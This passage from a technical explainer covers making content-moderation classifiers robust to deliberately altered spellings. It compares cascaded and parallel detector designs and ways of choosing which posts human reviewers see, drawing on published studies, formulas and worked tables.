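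### Updating as new alterations appear

People keep inventing new spellings, so a classifier that handles today's alterations needs regular updates. If it is trained only on the newest alteration, the changes that help with new examples can undo what it learned from earlier ones, a problem called forgetting. Kang and colleagues designed ContiGuard to prevent this by training a small BERT classifier on nine kinds of alteration, one after another, with help from a language model.

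For each post, GPT-4o-mini first writes down the likely meaning and any signs of toxicity. Its instructions require it to state how it will look for them, why that approach makes sense and what it found. For "What a folo", it might write that "folo" probably means "fool" and is an insult. BERT converts the post and this explanation into two lists of numbers, called features, and ContiGuard combines them:

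combined features = (*x* + *w* × *a*) / (1 + *w*),

where *x* stands for the features of the post, *a* for those of the explanation, and *w* for a weight between 0 and 1. A weight of 0 ignores the explanation and a weight of 1 counts it equally with the post. ContiGuard sets the weight separately for each post, based on how much the two sets of features differ. The explanations also connect different alterations. "Folo" and "f00l" share few tokens, but both can lead to the explanation "fool".

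ContiGuard then estimates how each feature affects the classifier's outputs for "toxic" and "acceptable". A feature that raises both outputs or lowers both does little to separate the labels, so ContiGuard trains the classifier to make a neutral prediction from such features alone. To strengthen the useful features, it also trains the classifier to give the correct label after the sign of every feature has been reversed. This is meant to make the boundary between the two labels depend less on the exact values an alteration produces.

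To limit forgetting, the system stores a few representative examples of each earlier alteration and mixes them into later training. It also penalises changes in the features of these stored examples. The table gives the average accuracy after all nine stages, over four orders of the alterations.

| Training method | Accuracy on altered text (%) |
|---|---|
| One alteration after another, with no protection against forgetting | 78.3 |
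| Best of eight existing methods for continual training | 81.0 |
| All nine alterations together | 85.9 |
| ContiGuard without the explanations | 82.0 |
| ContiGuard without stored examples | 84.7 |
| ContiGuard without the steps that strengthen and weaken features | 85.7 |
| Full ContiGuard | 86.5 |

The language model's explanations contributed most, and removing them lowered performance by 4.5 points. The steps that adjust features added less than one point, while the full system's results varied by almost two points depending on the order of the alterations.

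Training an ordinary BERT classifier on all nine alterations together came within 0.6 points of ContiGuard, without a language model. A platform that can keep its old examples may therefore do nearly as well by retraining from scratch on old and new examples together. BERT is small enough that this takes little compute. ContiGuard is more useful when a platform has to delete old posts, or when its collection has grown too large for frequent retraining.

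Kang and colleagues reported accuracy but no false-flag rate. At 86.5% accuracy, the miss rate and false-flag rate add up to about 27%, but the split between them is unknown. The full system is also slow and expensive because it calls a language model for every post. A cheaper version uses the explanations only in training and then classifies about 220 posts per second.

### Whether resistance carries over to new alterations

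Most of the gains so far are on alterations included in the classifier's training data. To test whether training on one alteration, such as repeated letters, helps with others, such as abbreviations, Kang and colleagues trained a separate BERT classifier on each of nine alterations and tested it on the other eight. Each classifier did well on its own alteration but worse on almost all the others, and in many cases no better than guessing.

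NoisyHate, the collection of real users' alterations, is the better test of how ContiGuard handles unfamiliar alterations, because ContiGuard had not trained on it. ContiGuard's 86.5% does not measure this, because by the final stage it had trained on all nine kinds. On NoisyHate, ContiGuard and its cheaper version both beat the 67.2% of the best detector in the original NoisyHate study and the 80.1% of GPT-4o-mini alone.

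This is good evidence that training on artificial alterations can help with real ones. It is weaker evidence about entirely new kinds of alteration, because real users also repeat letters and swap in symbols, and their alterations were milder than those in the training data. ContiGuard did better on NoisyHate when it trained on only 20% to 60% of its training examples. The researchers suggest that training on more of the extreme alterations made it fit them too closely. A team should therefore choose the amount of altered training data by testing on posts from its own platform rather than on more examples from the program that generated the training data.

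A classifier trained on altered examples still needs its input cleaned, even for alterations it has seen. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier whose training data included look-alike letters, numbers in place of letters and missing accents. Its F1 score, averaged over categories, was 0.496 on unaltered text and 0.405 across six alterations, three of which it had not trained on. Numbers in place of letters lowered the score to 0.415, even though the classifier had trained on them. Cleaning the text before classification recovered 6.9 of the 9 points lost across the six alterations and cut the share of changed decisions from 8.7% to 3.0%. The cleaning program was written to reverse the study's own alterations, so the gain on real posts would probably be smaller.

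## Arranging several classifiers in layers

Large language models handle many altered posts better than small classifiers do, but running one on every post is slow and expensive. Platforms therefore combine models in two basic ways. In a cascade, a lightweight first stage checks every post and decides which ones a stronger second stage receives. In parallel layers, several detectors check every post and any of them can flag it. A cascade saves computation but misses every violation that the first stage does not pass on. Parallel layers miss fewer violations but wrongly flag more acceptable posts, and they use more computation because every detector runs on every post.

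### How the first stage limits recall

In the simplest cascade, the first stage passes suspicious items on and lets the rest through as acceptable. The system catches a violation only if both stages do, so

cascade recall = first-stage recall × second-stage recall,

where the second-stage recall covers only the violations that reach the second stage. Suppose the first stage passes on 90% of plainly written violations but only 50% of altered ones, and the second stage catches 95% of the violations it receives.

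| | Plain violations | Altered violations |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage recall | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Second-stage recall | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Cascade recall | 0.855 | 0.475 |
| Cascade recall with a perfect second stage | 0.90 | 0.50 |

This cascade misses 52.5% of altered violations. A perfect second stage would reduce that only to 50%, while raising the first stage's recall on altered content from 0.50 to 0.60 would reduce it to 43%. A team that wants to catch more altered content may therefore gain more from improving the cheap first-stage model than from buying a better version of the expensive second-stage one.

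Doctors face the same problem when they order tests in sequence. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) points out that a patient whom the first test wrongly clears never takes the second, however accurate the second test is.

In return, this kind of cascade produces few false flags, because both stages must misclassify an acceptable post for it to be flagged. If the first stage sends 5% of acceptable posts to the second, and the second wrongly flags 2% of those, the overall false-flag rate is 0.1%.

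### TikTok's Filter-and-Refine

*Filter-And-Refine* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a cascade that TikTok uses on newly published videos. Its first stage, the router, compares each video with a bank of known harmful examples called seed videos. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains the comparison. A neural network converts each video into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. Training moves embeddings closer together for videos with the same kind of violation and farther apart for videos that look alike but have different labels. A new video's score is its highest similarity to any seed. Moderators choose some of the seeds, and software finds others in dense clusters of similar videos.

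The second stage, the ranker, is a language model with about 7 billion parameters that also accepts images. It receives features from the video and a question about the rules, and answers yes or no. The system converts the relative probability of the two answers into a score, so operators can set a threshold as with an ordinary classifier.

The router passes 2.5% of the videos to the ranker. Wang and colleagues report that the cascade uses 1.5% of the computation needed to run the large model on every video, but they do not explain why this share is smaller than the share of videos the ranker receives. In live tests on 12 kinds of violation, the number of automatic actions rose by 41% on average, and by 22% to 66% for individual kinds. Precision improved by 19%. If both figures compare the cascade with the same earlier system, the cascade caught considerably more violations than that system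 did.

None of these results measures how many violations the cascade missed, and neither does the offline test. In that test, the ranker reached an F1 score of 61.3%, compared with 36.8% for a conventional classifier. Wang and colleagues drew the test's 50,000 videos from the router's output, which is a sensible way to test the ranker because it only receives such videos in production. But violations that the router discarded could not appear in the test, so it cannot show whether the router missed 5% of violations or 50%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the router may miss violations.

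The ranker's training data has a similar gap, because its moderation examples match the mix of videos the router passes on. If the router discards most disguised violations, the ranker has few to learn from. A team that improves its router may therefore have to retrain the ranker as well.

### When the first stage is confidently wrong

Other cascades let the first stage flag items as well as clear them. *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap* (Hou, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a rule with two thresholds to compare four systems that search document collections with language models. A small model rejects documents that score at or below the lower threshold and accepts those that score at or above the upper one. The rest go to a large model. Platforms use the same rule to escalate posts to human reviewers.

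The rule works well if the first model's mistakes have middling scores. Altered input can break that assumption, because a comment with an unfamiliar word can still score near 0 or 1. With thresholds of 0.2 and 0.8, the logistic regression classifier from earlier flags "What a fool", which scores 0.88, and clears "What a folo", which scores 0.05. A large model would probably recognise the insult, but it never receives the comment.

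An alteration can change the system's decision without changing either model's classification. Suppose a post scores 0.35 in the first stage, which sends it to the large model, and the large model flags it. An altered version scores 0.15, so the first stage clears it. The small model rated both versions as probably acceptable, and the large model would have flagged the altered version too. A team that tested the two models separately would find no changed decisions, even though the cascade now lets the post through.

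Roblox, an online gaming platform, has a text filter with this weakness. Roblox's *Rethinking Chat for Fun, Gameplay, and Civility*, published in March 2026, describes three components:

1. Rules let the company block new terms within minutes of a real-world event.
2. Small specialised models, which Roblox trained with the help of a larger one, handle specific tasks such as finding prohibited words.
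3. Very large models decide cases in which the specialised models are uncertain.

Roblox added the third component because the specialised models reason poorly and struggle with evolving terms. The large models are too slow for live chat and often increase false flags, so Roblox does not send them every message. The company says the combination is better at detecting words with numbers or symbols in place of letters. That improvement depends on the specialised models being uncertain about such words. If they confidently clear a new code word, the large models do not check it.

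ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, built a cascade that measures uncertainty by entropy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2024), in *COEF-VQ*, define it as

entropy = −(*p*₁ log *p*₁ + *p*₂ log *p*₂ + …),

where each *p* is the probability that the small model gives to one of the possible labels. With two labels, entropy is highest when both have a probability of 0.5 and close to zero when one is nearly certain. Videos above an entropy threshold go to a large model. The table shows results for detecting inappropriate videos, with thresholds set to reach a precision of either 70% or 80%.

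| Model or entropy threshold | Videos sent to the large model (%) | Recall at 70% precision (%) | Recall at 80% precision (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model alone | 0 | 58.3 | 42.9 |
| 0.9 | 0.79 | 58.3 | 43.1 |
| 0.6 | 2.22 | 65.2 | 43.9 |
| 0.3 | 5.19 | 62.6 | 52.0 |
| Large model alone | 100 | 62.2 | 53.1 |

Dong and colleagues emphasise the threshold of 0.6. At 70% precision, the cascade with this threshold beat the large model while sending it only 2.22% of the videos. At 80% precision, the same cascade was barely better than the small model alone, and the threshold had to be lowered to 0.3 to get most of the large model's benefit. The best threshold therefore depends on how many false flags the platform can accept.

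In a ten-day live test, the cascade reduced the view rate of inappropriate videos by 9.9% compared with the small model, using at most 5% of the computing hardware the large model would need for all traffic. But a post with a score of 0.05 would not go to the large model even at the lowest threshold in the table, because the score's entropy is below 0.3.

Neither Wang's nor Dong's team tested altered input separately. The most direct evidence on how it affects a cascade comes from ordinary image classification. In *Accuracy and Robustness of Model Cascades Under Data Perturbations*, Mitra, Kushwaha and Bießmann (2026) trained a small and a large model on clean pictures from ten everyday categories. The small model passed a picture to the large one if its own confidence was below 0.7. The researchers then degraded the pictures with noise, blur, simulated weather and digital effects such as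 compression.

With mild noise, the large model was still 84% accurate and the small one 67%, so passing the right pictures to the large model would have helped. But the cascade's score for choosing those pictures fell from 0.69 on clean pictures to about 0.35 on noisy ones, on a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is ideal choice.

When the pictures degraded gradually over a sequence of frames, the share that the small model passed to the large one fell from 50.5% to between 34% and 39%, while the cascade's accuracy fell from 92% to between 80% and 85%. The cascade's predictions also changed less often from one frame to the next, which an operator could mistake for greater robustness. A drop in the share passed to the large model can look like a saving when it is caused by the small model becoming overconfident.

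The large model can also fail. In a 100-category version of the experiment, severe noise cut both models' accuracy to below 10%, so passing more pictures to the large model would not have helped. The experiment used simple models and small pictures, and none of the changes was designed to mislead the system. People who deliberately alter content can look for weaknesses in either stage, and *When Efficiency Backfires* (2026) reports that cascades of language models can fail under attack.

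### How parallel layers change both kinds of error

With two detectors in parallel, a violation gets through only if both miss it. If one detector misses a share *p*₁ of violations, the other misses a share *p*₂, and their misses are independent, then both miss a share *p*₁ × *p*₂. Two such detectors that each miss 30% of violations would together miss 9%.

In practice, detectors often miss the same items, a tendency called correlated failure. A misspelling that breaks the tokens of one text classifier may do the same to another. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, who measured such correlations among safeguards for language models, give the full formula:

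P(both miss) = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

Here *ρ* is the correlation between the two detectors' misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if the detectors miss exactly the same items. The second term adds the overlap beyond what chance would produce. With *p*₁ = *p*₂ = 0.3 and *ρ* = 0.6, that term is 0.6 × 0.21 = 0.126, and the joint miss rate is 0.09 + 0.126 = 0.216. Adding the second detector therefore lowers the miss rate from 30% to 21.6%, less than half the reduction it would achieve if the misses were unrelated.

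If one detector is much better than the other, the correlation between their misses can be moderate even when the weaker detector catches nothing that the stronger one misses. For example, if one misses 10% of violations and the other misses 50%, at most 10% of violations can get past both, and at that limit the correlation is only 0.33. Measuring how many of one detector's misses the other catches is therefore safer than relying on the correlation alone.

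The formula for false flags is similar. If the two detectors wrongly flag shares *f*₁ and *f*₂ of acceptable posts,

P(either wrongly flags) = *f*₁ + *f*₂ − P(both wrongly flag),

where the last term comes from the joint-miss formula with *f*₁ and *f*₂ in place of *p*₁ and *p*₂. Scientists combine medical and veterinary tests in the same way. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, for example, uses equivalent formulas for tests of an intestinal disease in sheep.

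The next table applies these formulas to two detectors that each miss 30% of violations and wrongly flag 1% of acceptable posts. It uses the same correlation for misses and false flags, although the two correlations can differ in practice. The precision column is based on a violation rate of 0.29%, the share of tweets that Tonneau and colleagues estimated to be hateful.

| Arrangement | Correlation | Recall (%) | False-flag rate (%) | Precision (%) |
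|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detector | – | 70.0 | 1.00 | 17 |
| Parallel, either can flag | 0 | 91.0 | 1.99 | 12 |
| Parallel, either can flag | 0.6 | 78.4 | 1.40 | 14 |
| Cascade, both must flag | 0 | 49.0 | 0.01 | 93 |
| Cascade, both must flag | 0.6 | 61.6 | 0.60 | 23 |

Unrelated errors are best for recall in the parallel design, but they nearly double the false-flag rate. In the cascade, they lower recall and almost eliminate false flags. A pair of detectors that works well in one arrangement may therefore work poorly in the other.

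Fanshawe and colleagues examined patients who took the same stool test for bowel cancer twice, a real example of tests whose errors overlap. One test caught 90% of cancers and correctly cleared 90.1% of the other patients. If the errors had been unrelated, flagging patients when either test was positive would have caught 99% of cancers and correctly cleared 81.1% of the others. Instead, the second test caught no additional cancers, and the pair correctly cleared 86.4% of the other patients. Only ten patients had cancer, so the result is imprecise, but it illustrates the danger of adding a second detector that misses the same cases as the first.

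TikTok's livestream moderation system cuts streams into 20-second clips and checks each clip with two different detectors in parallel (Yew, Xu and colleagues, 2025, *Dynamic Content Moderation in Livestreams*). One is a classifier trained on known kinds of violation, such as showing a film or a major sports event without permission. The other searches a collection of past violations for similar clips. The similarity search finds about 22% more violations than the classifier alone. In a long-running live test, the classifier reduced views of unwanted streams by about 4%, and adding the similarity search reduced them by a further 2 to 4 percentage points.

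Many of these violations are copies of existing material, so similarity matching suits them. Adding it as a second path might help much less with newly written insults.

Liang and colleagues also tested their retrieval system in parallel with a classifier, before Wang and colleagues used the method as a router. On three new trends, retrieval found between 96% and 100% of the violating videos, and the classifier found between 1% and 2%. Liang and colleagues do not explain how they found the full set of videos in each trend, so the exact recall is uncertain, but the difference is very large. Across the platform, adding retrieval increased the number of actions by 10.3%. When the two systems run in parallel, the classifier can still catch a violation unlike any seed video, whereas in a cascade that starts with retrieval, that violation never reaches the second stage.

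### Choices for the builder

The two designs can be combined by using two detectors that are cheap to run as the first stage of a cascade, operating in parallel, and passing on anything that either one flags. In the earlier example, the first stage caught 50% of altered violations. Adding a second detector with the same recall would raise that to 75% if the two detectors' misses were uncorrelated, or to 60% if the misses had a correlation of 0.6. With the same second stage, the cascade's overall recall would rise from 47.5% to 71% in the first case and 57% in the second. The second stage would also have to process more items, which increases the running cost.

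Order mainly affects cost if both stages have to agree before the system acts, because the same posts end up flagged either way. The average cost per item is

cost = *c*₁ + *q* × *c*₂,

where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the costs of running the two models and *q* is the share of items that the first passes on. If the large model costs 100 times as much as the small one and receives 5% of items, the cascade costs 6 units per item instead of 100. Raising the share to 20% increases the cost to 21 units, still about a fifth of the cost of using the large model for everything. Order affects decisions as well as cost when the first stage can flag or clear items by itself, because its confident mistakes become final.

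A larger model is also not always more accurate. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) notes that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform its reasoning model, which works directly from a written policy. OpenAI uses small, high-recall classifiers to find content about subjects such as biology or self-harm, then applies the detailed rules with the reasoning model. The first stage can be broad because recognising a subject is easier than deciding whether a post breaks a rule, but it can still miss posts whose subject is disguised.

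Thresholds should come from labelled examples, with altered violations examined separately. If a team wants the first stage to pass on 90% of altered violations, it can find the score that 90% of them exceed and then check how much ordinary traffic also exceeds it. Sometimes no threshold works. In the logistic regression example, "What a folo" scores the same as a neutral remark, so any threshold low enough to pass it on would also send every neutral post to the large model.

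Hou and colleagues offer a way to tell whether a problem lies in the lightweight model or in the thresholds. Using labels for the whole collection, they calculate the largest share of documents the lightweight model could have decided while the system still met its accuracy target. They call this share cascadeability and compare it with the share the model decided in practice. Low cascadeability means the model needs improvement, while a large gap between the two shares points to badly chosen thresholds.

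Hou and colleagues' accuracy target needs changing for moderation because violations are rare. If 0.29% of posts break the rules, a first stage that cleared everything would be 99.71% accurate. They also treat the large model's answers as correct, so their measure doesn't count violations that the large model misses. A moderation team can make the same comparison with a recall target and human labels.

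The detectors' inputs affect how much their failures overlap. Two text classifiers that receive the same bad transcript will both miss an insult that the transcription software left out. Giving one detector the transcript and another the original audio avoids that shared failure. For text, one detector could receive the raw characters, another the cleaned version and a third an image of the post as it appears on screen. Combining different inputs within one model can help too. In Yew and colleagues' tests, adding audio to a small classifier that used only images raised its average precision from 64.7% to 71.1%.

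Delay also depends on the arrangement. In a cascade, items that reach the second stage wait for both models. With parallel detectors, the system can act as soon as one flags an item. TikTok's livestream classifier takes about 0.4 seconds per clip and can act without waiting for the matching path, which takes about 4 seconds. Even a few seconds may be too long for a chat filter that has to finish before a message appears. OpenAI sometimes runs its reasoning model in the background and intervenes afterwards if it finds unsafe content, which avoids the wait but can expose people to the content first.

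Parallel layers usually need stricter thresholds because their false positives add up. TikTok sets its livestream models to 90% precision for automatic action and sends less certain cases to human reviewers. Raising the classifier's precision from 80% to 90% lowers its recall from 67% to 47%, so strict thresholds can cancel some of the benefit of adding a detector.

### Sampling past the first stage

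To find out what the first stage misses, an operator needs an independent review of a random sample of all items, whatever scores the first stage gave them. Singh and colleagues could measure Bluesky's 78% miss rate only because they drew posts at random as well as looking at flagged ones.

The sample has to be large because violations are rare. Suppose 1% of videos break the rules and a router discards 97.5% of all videos. If the router misses 10% of violations, about one in 975 discarded videos is a violation. If it misses half, about one in 195 is. Someone who browsed a few dozen discarded videos would probably find no violations in either case.

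If 0.29% of posts break the rules, a random sample needs about 34,500 posts to contain 100 violations. If the first stage caught 50 of those, its true recall would probably lie between 40% and 60%. If 11% of violations were altered, estimating recall on them with the same accuracy would take about nine times as many posts.

An operator can reduce this work by sampling posts with some scores more heavily than others. LOTUS, one of the systems that Hou and colleagues tested, samples high-scoring documents more often but also draws some uniformly from the whole collection. The calculation corrects for the uneven sampling by dividing each result by its chance of selection. If an operator reviews 1% of posts just below the threshold and 0.1% of those far below it, each missed violation found near the threshold counts as 100 and each one found far below it counts as 1,000. The low-scoring part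 of the sample is essential for altered content such as "What a folo", which would score low.

The large model can do much of the judging, but people also need to check some of the posts that it clears. A platform that reviews only the posts that one of its models has flagged never counts the violations that get past every layer. Fanshawe and colleagues describe the same problem in medical studies that give a definitive test only to patients with at least one positive result on an earlier test. Those studies cannot directly count the patients whom every earlier test missed.

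## Deciding which cases go to human reviewers

People can understand many altered posts that classifiers get wrong, but they can review only a tiny share of what users publish. In the second quarter of 2023, Facebook had about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month, or 4 million posts a month per reviewer, according to Facebook figures cited in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024). Software therefore has to choose which posts reviewers see, usually based on the classifier's score. An alteration that lowers the score can also keep the post from reaching a reviewer.

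### Setting the two thresholds

The two-threshold rule allows low-scoring posts, flags high-scoring ones and sends the rest to a person or, at Roblox, to a large language model.

Thimma Krishnaram, Hu and Saravanan (2026), in *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions*, chose thresholds for a hate speech classifier by limiting two kinds of error and then looking for the lowest review rate within those limits:

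minimise the review rate, subject to miss rate ≤ 5% and false-flag rate ≤ 10%.

An escalated post counts as neither a miss nor a false flag, because a person makes the decision. The limit on misses is stricter because the researchers considered missing hate a more serious error than a false flag. They tried 40 values for each threshold on 738 English statements. The best pair was 0.031 and 0.80, which gave a miss rate of 4.8%, a false-flag rate of 7.3% and a review rate of 13.4%.

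The miss rate was almost at its limit, so raising the lower threshold to reduce reviews would soon have pushed it over. The upper threshold ended up at the lowest value the researchers tried, with false flags still under 10%, so an even lower value might have reduced the review rate further.

An alteration can make this classifier confidently wrong, just as it can the first stage of a cascade. If a disguised violation scores 0.01, it falls below the lower threshold of 0.031 and the system allows it. No reviewer sees it unless a user reports it or the operator happens to draw it in a random sample. Hiring more reviewers would not help, because the post never enters their queue. The researchers checked the 5% limit on the miss rate only on plain English, so the rate on disguised posts could be far higher.

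### The same statements in English and Tamil-English

Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues then kept the thresholds fixed and changed the form of the statements. They used software to turn a labelled collection of English statements about 34 identity groups into code-mixed versions, which combine Tamil and English in one sentence, often with the Tamil in Latin letters. They inspected 500 of the generated pairs by hand and removed about 1,000 poor candidates, a quarter of the initial set. The final test had 3,017 statements, each in English, code-mixed and Tamil versions. They had trained the classifier, a multilingual BERT model, to detect hate only in English.

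The table shows results for the two-threshold rule and two alternatives. One alternative escalates posts based on the model's confidence, and the other based on disagreement between the model's outputs for two versions of a post.

| Input and escalation rule | Miss rate (%) | False-flag rate (%) | Review rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, two thresholds | 4.0 | 6.9 | 13.8 |
| Code-mixed, two thresholds | 1.1 | 10.4 | 29.7 |
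| Tamil, two thresholds | 0.9 | 6.0 | 63.7 |
| English, confidence | 4.1 | 3.1 | 19.7 |
| Code-mixed, confidence | 1.6 | 3.2 | 41.7 |
| Code-mixed, disagreement | 0.3 | 4.6 | 35.5 |

With two thresholds, 26.5% of decisions changed between the English and code-mixed versions. The review rate more than doubled and false flags rose by half, but the system missed less hate. When the hateful statements it had allowed in English were code-mixed, it sent 79% of them to review and flagged 12%. Code-mixing therefore raised the scores of most of these statements, whereas the misspelling "folo" lowered the score of an insult. The danger of a disguised post scoring 0.01 follows from the rule itself, and this study did not observe it.

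The system did worse on acceptable statements. It sent a third of those it had allowed in English to review when they were code-mixed. It sent "I don't think there is anything bad about being a Muslim" to review in English and flagged the code-mixed version as hate. The code-mixed version keeps the word "Muslim" but has most of the rest in Tamil. The classifier probably recognised the name of the group, which also appears in hateful training examples, but not the words that made the sentence harmless.

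The effect also depended on the classifier. With MetaHateBERT, 60.8% of decisions changed and the false-flag rate rose from 2.9% to 43.6%. With HateBERT, no decisions changed, but only because the system sent every statement to review in both forms. A team that measures only how often decisions change could mistake HateBERT's result for robustness.

Software generated the code-mixed sentences, and the researchers discarded those with clear errors, so real posts may be messier. The study also covers only one pair of languages. It is evidence that thresholds tuned on one form of language can fail on another, but weaker evidence of how large the effect would be on a particular platform.

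### Confidence and disagreement as reasons to escalate

The confidence rule in the table escalates a statement if the classifier's top label has a probability below 0.965. With only two labels, this is the same as a two-threshold rule set at 0.035 and 0.965. The much higher upper threshold explains why false flags fell and reviews rose. The rule does not escalate the disguised violation that scores 0.01, because the classifier's confidence that the post is harmless is 0.99.

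Disagreement-based escalation can catch such a post. It compares the classifier's decisions on the original and cleaned versions of each post and sends the post to a reviewer if they differ. A post that scores 0.01 in its original form and 0.60 after cleaning would reach a reviewer, but the classifier would still allow one that scores below 0.031 in both versions. In the study, the classifier allowed both versions of only 0.3% of hateful statements.

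On code-mixed statements, the disagreement rule missed fewer violations and sent fewer statements to reviewers than the confidence rule, but it raised more false flags. The comparison favours the disagreement rule, however, because the second version of each statement was the English original, the form the researchers had trained the classifier on. A live system would have to produce the second version itself by translating, cleaning or restoring the post, and mistakes in that step could hide a violation or create a false disagreement. Thimma Krishnaram and colleagues did not build such a step or measure its cost.

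The best second version depends on the alteration. A cleaned copy would not help with "folo", because both versions would get the same result, but a translated or restored copy might.

### How variation adds to the reviewers' load

Suppose a platform receives a million posts a day and escalates 13.8% of them, the rate for English in the study. Reviewers then receive 138,000 posts. If a tenth of the posts are code-mixed and have the higher review rate, the number becomes

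900,000 × 0.138 + 100,000 × 0.297 = 153,900.

Code-mixed posts would make up 10% of the traffic but 19% of the reviews, so people who write this way would wait for a decision more often. Applying the disagreement rule to code-mixed posts would raise the daily total to 159,700.

The increase could be larger on ordinary traffic, which contains far less hate than the study's collection. The published rates imply that the system sent about 16% of acceptable statements to review in English and about 40% in code-mixed form. If nearly all posts were acceptable, code-mixing in a tenth of them would add about 23,000 reviews a day instead of 15,900. The absolute numbers are probably too high for everyday conversation, because all the acceptable statements in the study were about identity groups and so resembled hate speech more than most posts do.

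Large platforms could not sustain such review rates. At Facebook's 2023 volume, escalating 13.8% of posts would have given each reviewer about 18,400 posts a day. A platform of that size has to work out how many reviews its staff can complete, then decide how to use them.

### Ranking posts when reviews are limited

Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation*, compared two ways of filling a fixed number of reviews. Toxicity-based review starts with the highest scores. Uncertainty-based review ranks comments by *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the score, so it starts with those near 0.5. The benefit of either method depends on how often reviewers receive comments that the model would have got wrong:

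combined accuracy = model accuracy + *a* × *e*,

where *a* is the share of comments that people review and *e*, the review efficiency, is the share of those that the model would have misclassified. If a model is 96% accurate, people review 5% of comments and the model would have misclassified 40% of those, the combined accuracy is 98%. At a review efficiency of 10%, it is 96.5%.

Kivlichan and colleagues trained BERT classifiers on Wikipedia discussion comments and tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from news sites. Simulated reviewers handled between 0.1% and 20% of the comments. In both settings, overall results were better when reviewers got the comments the model was least certain about than when they got those it scored as most toxic. On the Wikipedia comments, changing how comments were ranked for review helped more than any change to the model. Toxicity-based review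 became more efficient when people reviewed a large share of comments, but its overall results were still worse.

Uncertainty is useful only if the model tends to be uncertain when it is wrong. The news comments covered different topics from the training data and contained more new words and obfuscation. On these comments, a measure of how well uncertainty identified errors fell from 0.41 to 0.36 for the ordinary BERT classifier. Averaging ten separately trained classifiers did not prevent the drop. Part of the drop may be because errors were rarer on the news comments, which lowers this measure even if uncertainty ranks the comments equally well.

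Reviewers would miss the disguised violation that scores 0.01 under either ranking, because its uncertainty is only 0.0099 out of a maximum of 0.25 and its toxicity score puts it near the bottom of the other list. A team that expects obfuscation therefore needs to reserve some reviews for posts chosen another way.

### What a confidence score measures

A platform might want human reviewers to see posts that reasonable people disagree about, or posts where an automated mistake would have serious consequences. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, shows that one confidence score may serve only one of these aims. He audited a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text and costs about $0.000025 per comment. He used 142,658 comments from Civil Comments, a public dataset that records what share of human raters considered each comment toxic.

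For the first aim, Yadav tested whether the model was less confident about the quarter of comments that divided raters most. He used AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen comment from this group gets a higher uncertainty score than one from the rest. The model's confidence scored 0.46, slightly below the 0.5 expected by chance. The model was often most confident about sarcastic and coded comments that had split the raters.

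Averaging the model's uncertainty over six narrower questions, such as whether a comment was a threat, an insult or obscene, gave a better signal and raised the AUROC to 0.75. But the AUROC fell to 0.52 on a hate speech collection from another platform, probably because the six questions no longer matched what people disagreed about. The extra questions were unnecessary for specialist toxicity classifiers such as Perspective, because their ordinary confidence already tracked disagreement fairly well.

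For the second aim, Yadav assigned a penalty of 5 to leaving a toxic comment up, 1 to removing an acceptable one and 0.5 to a human review. He treated the share of raters who called a comment toxic as the probability that it was toxic, which makes the expected penalty of each choice easy to calculate.

| Probability that the comment is toxic | Cost of leaving it up | Cost of removing it | Cost of review |
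|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 | 4.50 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

Review saves most when the probability is around 0.17, where leaving and removing the comment cost the same. It saves nothing at 0.5, where raters disagree most, because simply removing the comment is equally cheap. In general, review is the cheapest choice when

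*h* / *m* < *p* < 1 − *h* / *f*,

where *p* is the probability that the comment is toxic, *h* the cost of a review, *m* the cost of a miss and *f* the cost of a false flag. With Yadav's costs, a platform should review comments with a probability between 0.1 and 0.5. A team that can put a price on each error can therefore calculate its two thresholds directly instead of setting error limits.

The model's confidence identified these costly errors better than the six questions did. Average cost across different amounts of review (lower is better) was 0.504 when escalating by confidence, 0.542 with the six questions, 0.546 with random choice and 0.417 with an ideal ranking. Confidence also did better in 12 of 15 combinations of costs, including every one in which a miss cost at least three times as much as a false flag.

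Yadav explains that much of this success was a coincidence. The model overestimated toxicity, so a score of 0.5 corresponded to a real probability of about 0.24, well within the range where human review is worthwhile. After he corrected the scores to match the raters' judgments, escalating comments near 0.5 was worse than choosing comments at random. Ranking the corrected scores by expected cost worked as well as using the original confidence, and it does not depend on the model overestimating toxicity.

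Yadav did not test altered comments separately, but his cost calculation shows why they are a problem. A score of 0.01 implies an expected cost of 0.05 for leaving the post up, so a review costing 0.50 seems wasteful. But if half of all posts with the same disguise break the rules, the true expected cost is 2.50. Correcting the scores on ordinary posts does not fix this. The team needs labelled examples of altered posts and a way to recognise them when they arrive, such as a record of what the cleaning step changed.

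### Signals other than the score

A moderation system could also escalate a post when several language models, or several copies of one, disagree about it. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, gave five copies of GPT-5.4-Nano different instructions, with one focused on preventing harm, for example, and another on protecting free expression. Each copy decided whether to keep or remove a post and explained why. Software then measured how similar the five explanations were. The researchers counted the copies as agreeing if at least four made the same decision.

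| Explanations | Decisions | Posts | Mean disagreement among human raters (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Disagree | 635 | 0.73 |
| Similar | Disagree | 127 | 0.81 |

The copies disagreed on 762 of the 1,000 posts, far too many to escalate. Wawer and Chudziak suggest concentrating on the 127 where the copies gave similar explanations but reached different decisions. Here the copies seem to interpret the post in much the same way but give different weight to harm and free speech, and a person should make that choice. Human raters also disagreed most about these posts, though only slightly more than about the 635 with different explanations.

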